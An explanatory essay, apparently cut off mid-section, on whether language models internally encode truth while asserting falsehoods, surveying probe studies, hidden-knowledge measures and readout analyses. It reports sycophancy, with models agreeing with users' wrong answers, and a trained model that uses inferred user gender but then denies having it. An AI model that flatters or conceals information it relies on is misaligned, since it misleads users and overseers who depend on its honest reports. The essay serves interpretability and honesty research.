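# Can a language model know the truth internally yet be indifferent to it as a whole?

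## The gap between what a model encodes and what it says

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers can record its internal activity while it runs, and they can often work out from that activity whether a statement in the prompt is true. A truth-tracking feature is a pattern of internal activity from which an observer can tell truth from falsity with better than chance accuracy. Sometimes a model asserts a statement that its own truth-tracking feature marks as false. We call this the test case. People who describe such cases tend to say that the model "knows" better, or that it "lies". It is unclear whether either word applies, and if so, whether it applies to the whole model or to some part of it.

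In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, lists of premises and asked whether a candidate conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained a single edit that broke the logic, usually a switch from positive to negative or the reverse. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet when a valid conclusion was paired with a broken one, a simple classifier that used the model's internal state scored the valid one higher about 96% of the time, even though it was trained without examples of the logical structure being tested.

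### From prompt to answer

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and then revises that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Most current chatbots use this design, called the transformer. The model predicts the next token only from the list at the last position after the last layer, so anything it has computed about a statement must reach that list to affect the answer.

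The attention heads and feed-forward layers are the model's components, and they don't overwrite the list. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the running state as a sum:

final state = starting state + contribution of component 1 + … + contribution of component n

The readout, the last step of the computation, multiplies the final state by a fixed matrix to give every possible next token a score, called its logit. A standard function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final state is a sum of the components' outputs and the multiplication is linear, each logit is also a sum, with a direct contribution from each component, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. (A normalisation step first rescales the state, which for any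 one input roughly amounts to reweighting the contributions.) When the choice is between YES and NO, the answer is YES if the margin, the YES logit minus the NO logit, is positive, and NO if it is negative.

A model's margin can reflect whether a conclusion is valid even when its answer does not. Suppose one component adds 2 to the margin when a conclusion is valid and subtracts 2 when it is broken, while the rest of the network always adds 5. The margin is then 7 or 3. Both are above zero, so the model answers YES each time, even though the margins separate valid from broken conclusions perfectly. Qwen3-0.6B came close to this. Its margins ranked the valid conclusion above the broken one in about 89% of pairs, and all of them were on the YES side of zero.

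Later components also read what earlier ones have added, so a feature can affect the answer directly, through the readout, or indirectly, through later layers that respond to it.

Many systems sample the next token from the model's probabilities, so a model whose logits favour the truth can still produce a falsehood by chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against inferring a preference from such an output. The test case excludes these accidents by covering only models whose logits favour the false assertion.

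A model's parameters are set in two broad phases of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more probable. Developers then turn the model into an assistant, partly by having people rate different answers to the same prompt and training the model to make the higher-rated kind more likely. Villuri and colleagues observe that raters reward fluent, confident and agreeable answers, and that nothing in this process directly supervises the model's internal states, which pretraining doesn't supervise either.

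A model can still develop a feature that tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced creatures that track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product. Registering which statements are true may likewise make text easier to predict. But neither phase of training requires this feature to determine what the model asserts.

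### What a probe does

The classifier in the Qwen experiment was a probe. To build one, researchers run a model on many statements they already know to be true or false and save its internal state at a chosen layer and token. They then fit one weight for each number in the state, so that the weighted sum predicts "true" or "false". The probe receives only the state, not the statement. If it also predicts correctly on new statements, the state contains information about them that a weighted sum can recover.

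A probe's success in recovering truth from a model's internal state supports only a modest conclusion. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later computation. The probe may also have picked up something other than truth. Test sets need uncontroversial facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that for such facts, being true coincides with being easy to verify online and with being something most Westerners believe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes applied to deceptive answers, likewise treats the recoverability of truth as a claim about decoding, which leaves open whether the model believes or uses the information.

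### Information, belief, knowledge and honesty

Ordinary speech runs together four things that the test case pulls apart.

Carrying information is the least demanding condition. A state carries information about a fact when it varies reliably with that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives an example from Fred Dretske. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, guide them down towards the sediment and away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets indicate where the safe water lies, but Dretske did not credit the bacteria with full-fledged beliefs. For those, he required a whole set of such indicators, integrated with one another and acquired partly through learning. So even a state that tracks a fact and guides behaviour may fall short of belief.

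To believe something is to take it to be true, but philosophers disagree about what this consists in. Representationalists hold that a believer has an internal representation that is available for relevant inferences and for deciding how to get what the believer wants. Merely storing the representation is not enough. Dispositionalists regard the internal mechanism as incidental and look at what the believer does and would do, such as agreeing with the statement, showing surprise when it turns out false, or relying on it in plans. Neither view equates believing something with saying it. For example, a Muscovite in 1937 could believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and keep quiet.

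Most epistemologists think that knowledge requires a true and well-founded belief, but few think that such a belief is enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). A thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, and happens to find real water there under a rock, had a true belief and some reason for it, but was right by luck. A few philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief at all. Colin Radford imagined a quiz contestant, Albert, who gives the right year for Queen Elizabeth's death while convinced that he is only guessing. Albert once learned the date and gets most such questions right, so Radford held that he knows it without believing it. If Radford is right, one could perhaps say that Qwen3-0.6B knew which conclusions were valid without attributing any belief to it. On the majority view, saying that the model knew implies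 that it had a belief, and a probe score of 96% isn't enough to show that.

Honesty is a match between what a speaker asserts and what the speaker believes, so a person who sincerely repeats an error is honest but wrong. Many tests of "honesty" in language models measure accuracy instead, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *The MASK Benchmark*. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) adopt a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. (In everyday usage, lying typically also requires an intent to deceive.) Under that definition, the test case is a lie only if the feature amounts to a belief. Their example is a model trained to call the sky green. The model may still represent the sky as blue, it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned the response as a reflex, without representing it as false.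 Speech can also be neither honest nor a lie. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

### Three variants of the test case

The test case as stated doesn't specify what role the feature plays in producing the answer. There are three main possibilities, and a judgment about belief or honesty that fits one may not fit the others.

**Variant (a): the feature has no effect on the answer.** Neither the readout nor any later component uses the feature in a way that affects the answer, so reversing it would leave the answer unchanged. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a likely example from tests on true and false statements with and without negation. Probes recovered the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several models that had only been pretrained did not use it in their answers.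 Villuri and colleagues describe a similar condition, in which a probe separates true from false statements while the margin ranks them no better than chance. Both results support variant (a) but don't prove it, since a feature could still influence an answer in a way that doesn't favour the truth.

**Variant (b): the feature affects the answer, but other influences outweigh it.** This is the arithmetic of 2 against 5. Qwen3-0.6B looks like a real instance, although it would take an experiment that alters the feature to show that the feature moves the margin. Sycophancy might seem a more familiar instance. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and it counts a model as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when nobody has voiced an opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models agreed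 with a user's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions 63.7% of the time on average, and the highest rate for any one model was 95.1%.

A user's wrong opinion seems to change which answer a model retrieves, rather than override a correct answer the model has already formed. In the model that Wang and colleagues traced most closely, a strong preference for the correct answer never formed once the user had given an opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that the attention heads that retrieve the answer strongly encode the correct one when no opinion is present and the user's wrong one when it is. Sycophancy is therefore an instance of the test case, under variant (b), only if some feature elsewhere in the model still marks the user's claim as false.

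**In variant (c), the model uses the feature to work out what to conceal**, so its false answer depends on the truth. If the feature were reversed, the model would have nothing to hide. Cooney and colleagues trained models to behave somewhat like this. One treats every user as female. Asked to translate a first-person account of a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. Asked directly whether it took the user to be male or female, it first wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny it, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender. The evidence here is the written reasoning and the grammar, whereas the test case has an internal feature, and the researchers trained the habit deliberately. The example still shows that variant (c) requires a model to use a piece of information in one answer and withhold it in another.

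A false output alone cannot establish variant (c). Shkolnikov imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the fact, but nothing in it selects the false report for being false or profitable. Shkolnikov proposes comparing how often a model denies a trade it made, which protects its gains, with how often it confesses to a trade it never made, which protects nothing. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, its false reports are not purely random.

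### The comparison with a company

A company's engineers may know that a product is unsafe while the company says that it is safe. Few people find this paradoxical, because the engineers and the company are different subjects, and we can ask whether and how the engineers' findings reached the people who write the company's statements. Each variant has a counterpart in this example. Perhaps nobody read the engineers' report (a). The engineers may have voted on the safety committee and lost (b). Or the lawyers may have studied the report to decide which questions the press office should dodge (c). Most people would judge the company quite differently in these cases, even if the press release were identical.

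The theory of judgment aggregation studies procedures for combining several members' judgments into one, and it shows how sound individual judgments can produce an unsound collective one. Theories of group belief are attempts to specify when a group believes something, whatever its members believe individually. Both look useful for understanding a network whose output is a sum of contributions from its components.

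The comparison has an obvious weakness, because engineers have beliefs in the full sense, whether or not companies do, and can resign or talk to a newspaper, while an attention head may carry information only in the way the bacterium's magnet does. The theories may still help explain how the states of the parts relate to those of the whole, but we can't assume that a model's parts have beliefs.

### Three candidate answers

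One answer to the test case is that the model believes the truth but asserts something else. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives this some support. It concludes from models' choices in decision problems that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models will do. This answer is most natural for variant (c), where the truth shapes other things the model does. In variant (a), a belief in the truth would not help predict what the model asserts.

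Another answer is that only parts of the model encode the truth, and the model as a whole doesn't believe it. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for something like this when they consider a model that tracks truth in different ways for different subjects, without any single representation that functions as a belief. Anyone who gives this answer still has to say what the whole model believes, if anything. It might believe the falsehood it asserts, or have no view.

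The remaining answer is that the word "belief" fits neither the model nor its parts. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, defends a moderate version of this as a point about how to use words. "Belief" ordinarily applies to creatures that can check whether a pot is full of water, and then change what they say and do. A program that only converses can't do that, so Shanahan would not use the word for it without caveats, though it is natural to say loosely that a chatbot "thinks" something. The need for caveats shrinks as a system gains abilities such as taking in images, retrieving web pages, running code or controlling a robot, so on this view the answer may differ between systems.

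## What probes show about truth inside language models

Which of these answers is right depends partly on what a probe has detected. A high probe score might come from truth, familiarity, or something as shallow as the presence of the word "not". Much of the research since the first truth probes has been an attempt to tell these apart.

### How to train and test a truth probe

A typical experiment goes as follows.

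1. Researchers collect a few thousand statements that they can confidently label, about half of them false. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" would be a true one and "Rome is the name of a country" a false one.
2. They save the model's state for each statement, usually at the last token, because only the state there can reflect the whole statement.
3. They fit the probe's weights. The most common kind of probe computes p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the saved state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A well-fitted probe gives a p close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.
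4. They test the probe on statements they held back, preferably about another subject. A probe that has only ever dealt with cities may have learned something about cities.
5. They repeat all this at other layers, since nobody knows in advance where the information is easiest to read.

The saved state can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probe's weights define a direction in that space, which researchers call a truth direction, and the probe scores each statement by how far along it the statement's point lies. Papers often report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

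### The first truth probes

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an experiment of this kind in 2023 as *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They used OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model, and 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They tested each probe, a small neural network, on a subject left out of its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with the larger LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes correctly classified between 69% and 88% of the statements on these six subjects, depending on the subject and the layer.

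Probes like these can only learn from statements that people are able to label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one that answers Yes and one that answers No. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

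[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency condition, which penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could meet it by giving 0.5 every time, so the other term penalises a probe when neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Before training, the researchers subtract the average state of all the Yes texts from each Yes text's state, and do the same for the No texts. Otherwise the probe could get a low total by detecting which word the text ends with.

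On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. (CCS sorts the answers into two groups without identifying which group is true, so Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.) They also put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a prompt can change a model's answers while leaving the information in its internal state intact.

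### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann then tried their probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had scored 81% to 83% on plain scientific facts, but they scored 37% to 41% on the negated ones, which is worse than chance. Adding the plain versions of the same facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. Whatever the original probes had found correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in their negations.

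CCS did no better. With plain statements and their negations as the paired texts, its probes met both conditions of the formula almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers they had learned to detect negation, giving plain sentences an average of 0.97 or more and negated ones 0.04 or less. This is perfectly consistent because one sentence in each pair always gets a high value and the other a low one. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this but did not. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to CCS's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the difference in wording is removed.

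Better data can't fully solve this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that "true and commonly believed" also passes the consistency test, because the probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it lacks it add up to 1. The same holds for truth combined with any other property. Labelled data has the same weakness, because uncontroversial facts also tend to be easy to verify online.

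Later work has found directions that separate true from false sentences even when the sentences are negated, at least for simple facts. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10, the probe was nearly perfect on the plain sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones, meaning it ranked false sentences above true ones. Perhaps the early layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, which makes a plain sentence true and a negated one false. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence. Probing too early a layer can't fully explain why probes failed in Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier tests, because they only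 probed layers near the end of their model. They also used an older model and a more varied set of facts.

The directions that Poulis and colleagues found also had limits. The researchers gave the model claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on such claims reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. Results for arithmetic were similar, good for a single operation and much worse for two or three. The direction also changed when the model was asked whether a statement was correct before seeing it. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one.

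In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophantic lies, but a single probe trained on every domain at once worked well. Models may therefore have a general representation of truth that the factual probes missed. The single probe's success doesn't prove this, because a probe computes a weighted sum and could be adding together several narrow signals.

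Negating the question instead of the statement also disrupts probes. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models judge proposed answers to questions. A probe fitted while the model was responding to "Is the proposed answer correct?" had an AUROC of 0.815. When they changed the last word to "incorrect", the probe's AUROC fell to 0.650, and the model's own answers did about as badly, at 0.665. They then ran each input under several different instructions and subtracted the resulting states from one another. Since the input stayed the same, the differences had to come from the instructions, and they lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. Removing those directions from the probe's weights brought its AUROC back to 0.802. So the model's assessment of the answer was still there, but mixed with information about how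 to express it. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

### When a probe and an output disagree

By 2023 several researchers had noticed that probes were somewhat more accurate than the models' own answers, and some took this to mean that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked how confident each side was when the two disagreed. One of their examples is the question "Is Sting a police officer?", to which a model gave "yes" a probability of 70% while the probe favoured "no". They distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

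- *Confabulation*: the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- *Deception*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues put the word in quotation marks, because they didn't mean to attribute an intention to the model.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

Only "deception" closely resembles the test case. In the two models studied, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, it was rare on two of the three sets of questions. It was more common on the third, a collection of true and false claims, but the probes also made more errors there. Most of the probes' advantage came from being less confident when they were likely to be wrong.

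Liu and colleagues also noted that the comparison was uneven, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. When they trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two of the three sets and trailed it by 1.7 points on the third. These models are old and weak, but the same unevenness affects newer comparisons.

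### Measuring hidden knowledge

A probe that rejects a wrong answer may still contain no hint of the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measured how well a model ranks many possible answers to the same question. They start from some method of scoring answers, and form every pair that consists of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

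K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs).

The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, although the experiment used only one wording per question. A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a higher average K than any external one, by more than chance would explain.

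For instance, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. There were two correct candidate answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct when asked | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
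| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

When answers are scored by the model's probability of generating them, "Volvo" beats every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so K is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is correct raises K to 5/8, with the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" not counted as a win. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its scores are low. If we read them as probabilities and asked for a yes or no, the probe would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones. A perfect K means only that the correct answers score higher than the incorrect ones, which is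 less than the word "knows" suggests.

The experiment tested three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The researchers asked for a person's spouse, a product's maker, a book's author or a musician's record label, because these are hard to guess and easy to check. For each question, they took the model's default answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the correct answer if it was missing. Another language model then graded all the answers. The external methods were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the model's own response when asked whether the answer was correct.

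The probe's training data came from 2,000 separate questions that the model answers correctly by default, with each correct answer paired with a wrong one sampled from the same model. If the data had included questions the model can't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows the subject, which wouldn't help it choose between answers to the same question.

The probe gave a higher K than any external method in all twelve combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external method, so a K of 0.5 would become 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external method was always to ask the model whether an answer was correct. This suggests that part of the difficulty is in producing a correct answer, since a model can do better at recognising one.

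For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list for these questions, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one in 9% of all questions. That share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

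The 9% of cases are evidence that the probe has not just learned to recognise answers that the model finds likely. It could have learned this in training, where the correct answers were the ones the model gives by default and the wrong ones came from sampling at a setting that makes unlikely answers more common. But a probe that had learned likelihood would put an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts near the bottom. The uneven comparison that Liu and colleagues described is harder to dismiss, because the probe had labelled examples to learn from and the three external methods had none. The definition also compares the probe with every possible external method, and the experiment tried only three, so a better use of the output probabilities might close some or most of the gap.

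### Truth or recall?

Models often state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored information, regardless of whether the answer is true. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near the word "Chicago", so a model may say he was born there instead of in Honolulu. It would then be drawing on a real association with Obama, much as it does when it gets a fact about him right. With an obscure person, it has no association to draw on and just names some city.

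To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the predictions changed more than they did on average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B made 8,787 errors on 12,293 prompts, and 1,406 of them were associated with the subject. Methods for detecting hallucinations separated the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for the associated errors was 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

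Some of this similarity comes from the sorting procedure, which selects errors that depend on the subject in the way correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues found the same pattern when they disturbed other parts of the computation, including the states at the subject's name and at the last token. Associated errors were also more common for better-known subjects, rising from 1% of answers about the least popular subjects to 14% for the most popular. A probe that performs well on a mixture of questions may therefore be weakest on the well-known subjects that people ask about most.

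For the test case, this means that a false answer often comes without any readable signal that it is false. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may have no such signal, in which case it is simply mistaken. The hidden-knowledge experiment answers part of the objection because it compares answers to the same question, which holds the subject fixed. BMW is strongly associated with the name B58, yet the probe ranked it below Volvo. But that is a single example, and a probe could still succeed on many questions by ranking answers by how strongly the model associates them with the subject.

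### Two sources of the signal

A probe's score can also depend on different information for different answers. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations, then blocked information in the question's key words from reaching the answer. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", those words are "capital" and "South Carolina". The researchers call cases where the probe's prediction flipped question-anchored, and cases where it hardly changed answer-anchored. When they deleted the question and gave the model only its own answer, the predictions in the answer-anchored cases still stayed about the same.

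Question-anchored cases tended to involve well-known subjects and correct answers, while answer-anchored cases were more common for obscure subjects, about which the model had less stored knowledge. A probe could also identify the type of case from the model's undisturbed internal state, and detectors that used this information improved by up to 10%.

An answer-anchored verdict seems unlikely to reflect knowledge that the answer is correct. If it doesn't depend on the question, it may show only that the answer looks like a hallucination. This isn't certain, because models often repeat the question in their answers. A sentence saying that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House contains most of the information needed to check it. Still, two identical probe scores can rest on quite different evidence, and only one of them may involve comparing the answer with a stored fact.

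### Does a model's own state tell us more than another model's?

If a probe reads something like a model's own assessment of what it knows, it should predict that model's accuracy better from the model's own states than from another model's states on the same question. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They recorded each model's state at the end of the question, before any answer, and trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, using either that model's states or a different model's.

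On the full sets of questions, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage in predicting its success. The models were right and wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics, so knowing whether a question is hard for Gemma is often enough to predict whether Llama will succeed. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions of this kind, a model's own states predicted its success better in every combination they tried. The advantage was modest. When they added the larger Qwen-3-32B to the comparison, the statistically significant gains, averaged over layers, were between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. They found no advantage on mathematics.

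The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 or 15, which would make sense if it came from retrieving facts that only one of the models has stored. The difficulty of a mathematics problem seems to depend on the problem itself, which any model can read.

These results weaken the idea that such probes reveal a model's private view of its own abilities, since the probes mostly detect how hard the question is. The results have less bearing on whether a model knows a particular fact, because knowledge can be shared, as when two people both know that Paris is in France.

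### True, false and neither

Most truth probes classify every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no information either way. They also criticise the common assumption that researchers' labels match what the model has learned, since a statement may be about, for example, a city the model has never come across. They likewise reject the assumption that the relevant signal is always at the last token.

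Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested for a third possibility, that a statement is neither true nor false to the model. They made up names and wrote statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to be true or false. Ordinary probes often confidently classified these as true or false, even with an added procedure that allowed them to abstain. The researchers then built a probe with separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither", which searches all the tokens of a statement for the signal. Across 16 open models, it outperformed the ordinary probes and transferred better to new subjects.

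The "true" and "false" detectors did not point in exactly opposite directions, whereas they would have if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one scale. Evidence that a model lacks support for a statement therefore differs from evidence that it represents the statement as false, and the test case requires the latter. When a two-way probe classifies a statement as false but the model asserts it, the model may just be guessing. The made-up names are an imperfect stand-in for ignorance, however, because a model might recognise "Staakess" as an odd word, which is different from lacking information about a real but obscure town. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call for further checks of this.

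### The size of the models

A probe needs access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely release for their commercial models, so academic researchers mostly work with models that anyone can download. Poulis and colleagues, Cheang and colleagues, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad all used models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, none of which is a frontier model of 2026.

A few of the findings hold for somewhat larger models. Luo and colleagues found their two sources of the signal in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The method of Jang and colleagues worked on a model of 32 billion, where negating the question had lowered the ordinary probe's AUROC to 0.42. Ashuach and colleagues also got broadly the same results with a model of that size. Gekhman and colleagues stopped at 9 billion because generating and marking 1,000 answers per question takes a lot of computation. Their figure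 of 40% is hard to extrapolate because two models of almost the same size had gaps of 14% and 57%.

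## How a correct internal verdict fails to reach the answer

A probe can show that a model's state contains information about truth, but not where that information is lost before the model answers. Villuri and colleagues looked for where this happens in Qwen3-0.6B, the model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. Most of the information was still present near the end of the model's computation, and changing a single number recovered much of it.

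### What the probe detected

The questions came from 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 subjects, and the probe scored an AUROC of 0.96 on structures left out of its training. Counting the words a conclusion shared with the premises gave only 0.76. Probes on the first few layers did little better than chance, and the score rose until about layer 16, which suggests that the model computes something about validity rather than just passing on a surface feature of the text.

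This signal is only partly logical. A false conclusion can look implausible by itself, and when the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.82. But some of the false conclusions used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, much as "Anna paid Ben" might become "Ben paid Anna". For these, the AUROC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so at least some of the signal comes from comparing the conclusion with the premises.

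### From state to margin to answer

The readout's matrix contains a list of weights for each token. Subtracting the weights for NO from the weights for YES gives a single list, u, and the margin for a final state h is

m = u · h

The sign of m determines the answer if the model has to choose between the two words. The readout therefore works like a probe with weights u and a threshold of zero, except that nobody fitted the weights or the threshold to these logic questions.

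Information about validity never increases along this path. Anyone who has the final state can compute the margin, and anyone who has the margin can work out the answer. The best prediction of validity from the state is therefore at least as good as the best from the margin, which is at least as good as the best from the answer. The steps can't be reversed, because many states share a margin, and margins of 3 and 7 both produce a YES.

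In Qwen3-0.6B, the AUROC fell from 0.96 for the probe to 0.89 for the margin and 0.50 for the answer, so the biggest loss came at the last step. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. (The probe used layer 18, so some of the smaller drop from 0.96 to 0.89 may happen in the layers after it and not at the readout.)

A model can answer wrongly even when its logits carry the correct answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a minimal example in which the correct answer is either 0 or 1. The model's logit for "0" is always 0, while its logit for "1" is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when the correct answer is 1. The model therefore answers "0" every time. A probe on its state could be right in every case the model gets wrong, which would make it look as if the readout had discarded the answer, but the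 logit for "1" still distinguishes the two cases perfectly.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a final-layer probe recovered the correct value in 74% of the trials that a model got wrong, compared with about 2% expected from guessing. The correct value may also have been recoverable from the logits.

### Three failures and how to tell them apart

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to work out why.

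| Failure | Probe AUROC | Margin AUROC | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | high | high | moving the threshold |
| Readout direction misses the feature | high | about 0.5 | changing the state or the readout |
| No verdict | low | low | nothing that relies on reading the state |

A misplaced threshold resembles variant (b) of the test case, where the feature affects the margin m but something else outweighs it. A readout direction u that misses the feature resembles variant (a), because moving the final state at right angles to u leaves m unchanged, and no later components could be affected by the change. If the model has no internal verdict, it has no truth-tracking feature, so the test case doesn't apply. However, a low score from a simple probe can't rule out information stored in a more complicated form.

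None of the three resembles variant (c), in which the model uses the truth to work out what to conceal. The closest result came by accident, when Villuri and colleagues told models to answer "B" if a conclusion was supported and "A" otherwise. Under one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked valid and broken conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse. They think the model attached its verdict to the wrong letter. A model that systematically denied whatever it registered as true would also score close to 0, so the margin alone can't show whether the model mixed up the letters or concealed the truth.

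### Moving the threshold

If the problem is a misplaced threshold, moving it should help. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Answering YES only when the margin exceeded about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81% and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

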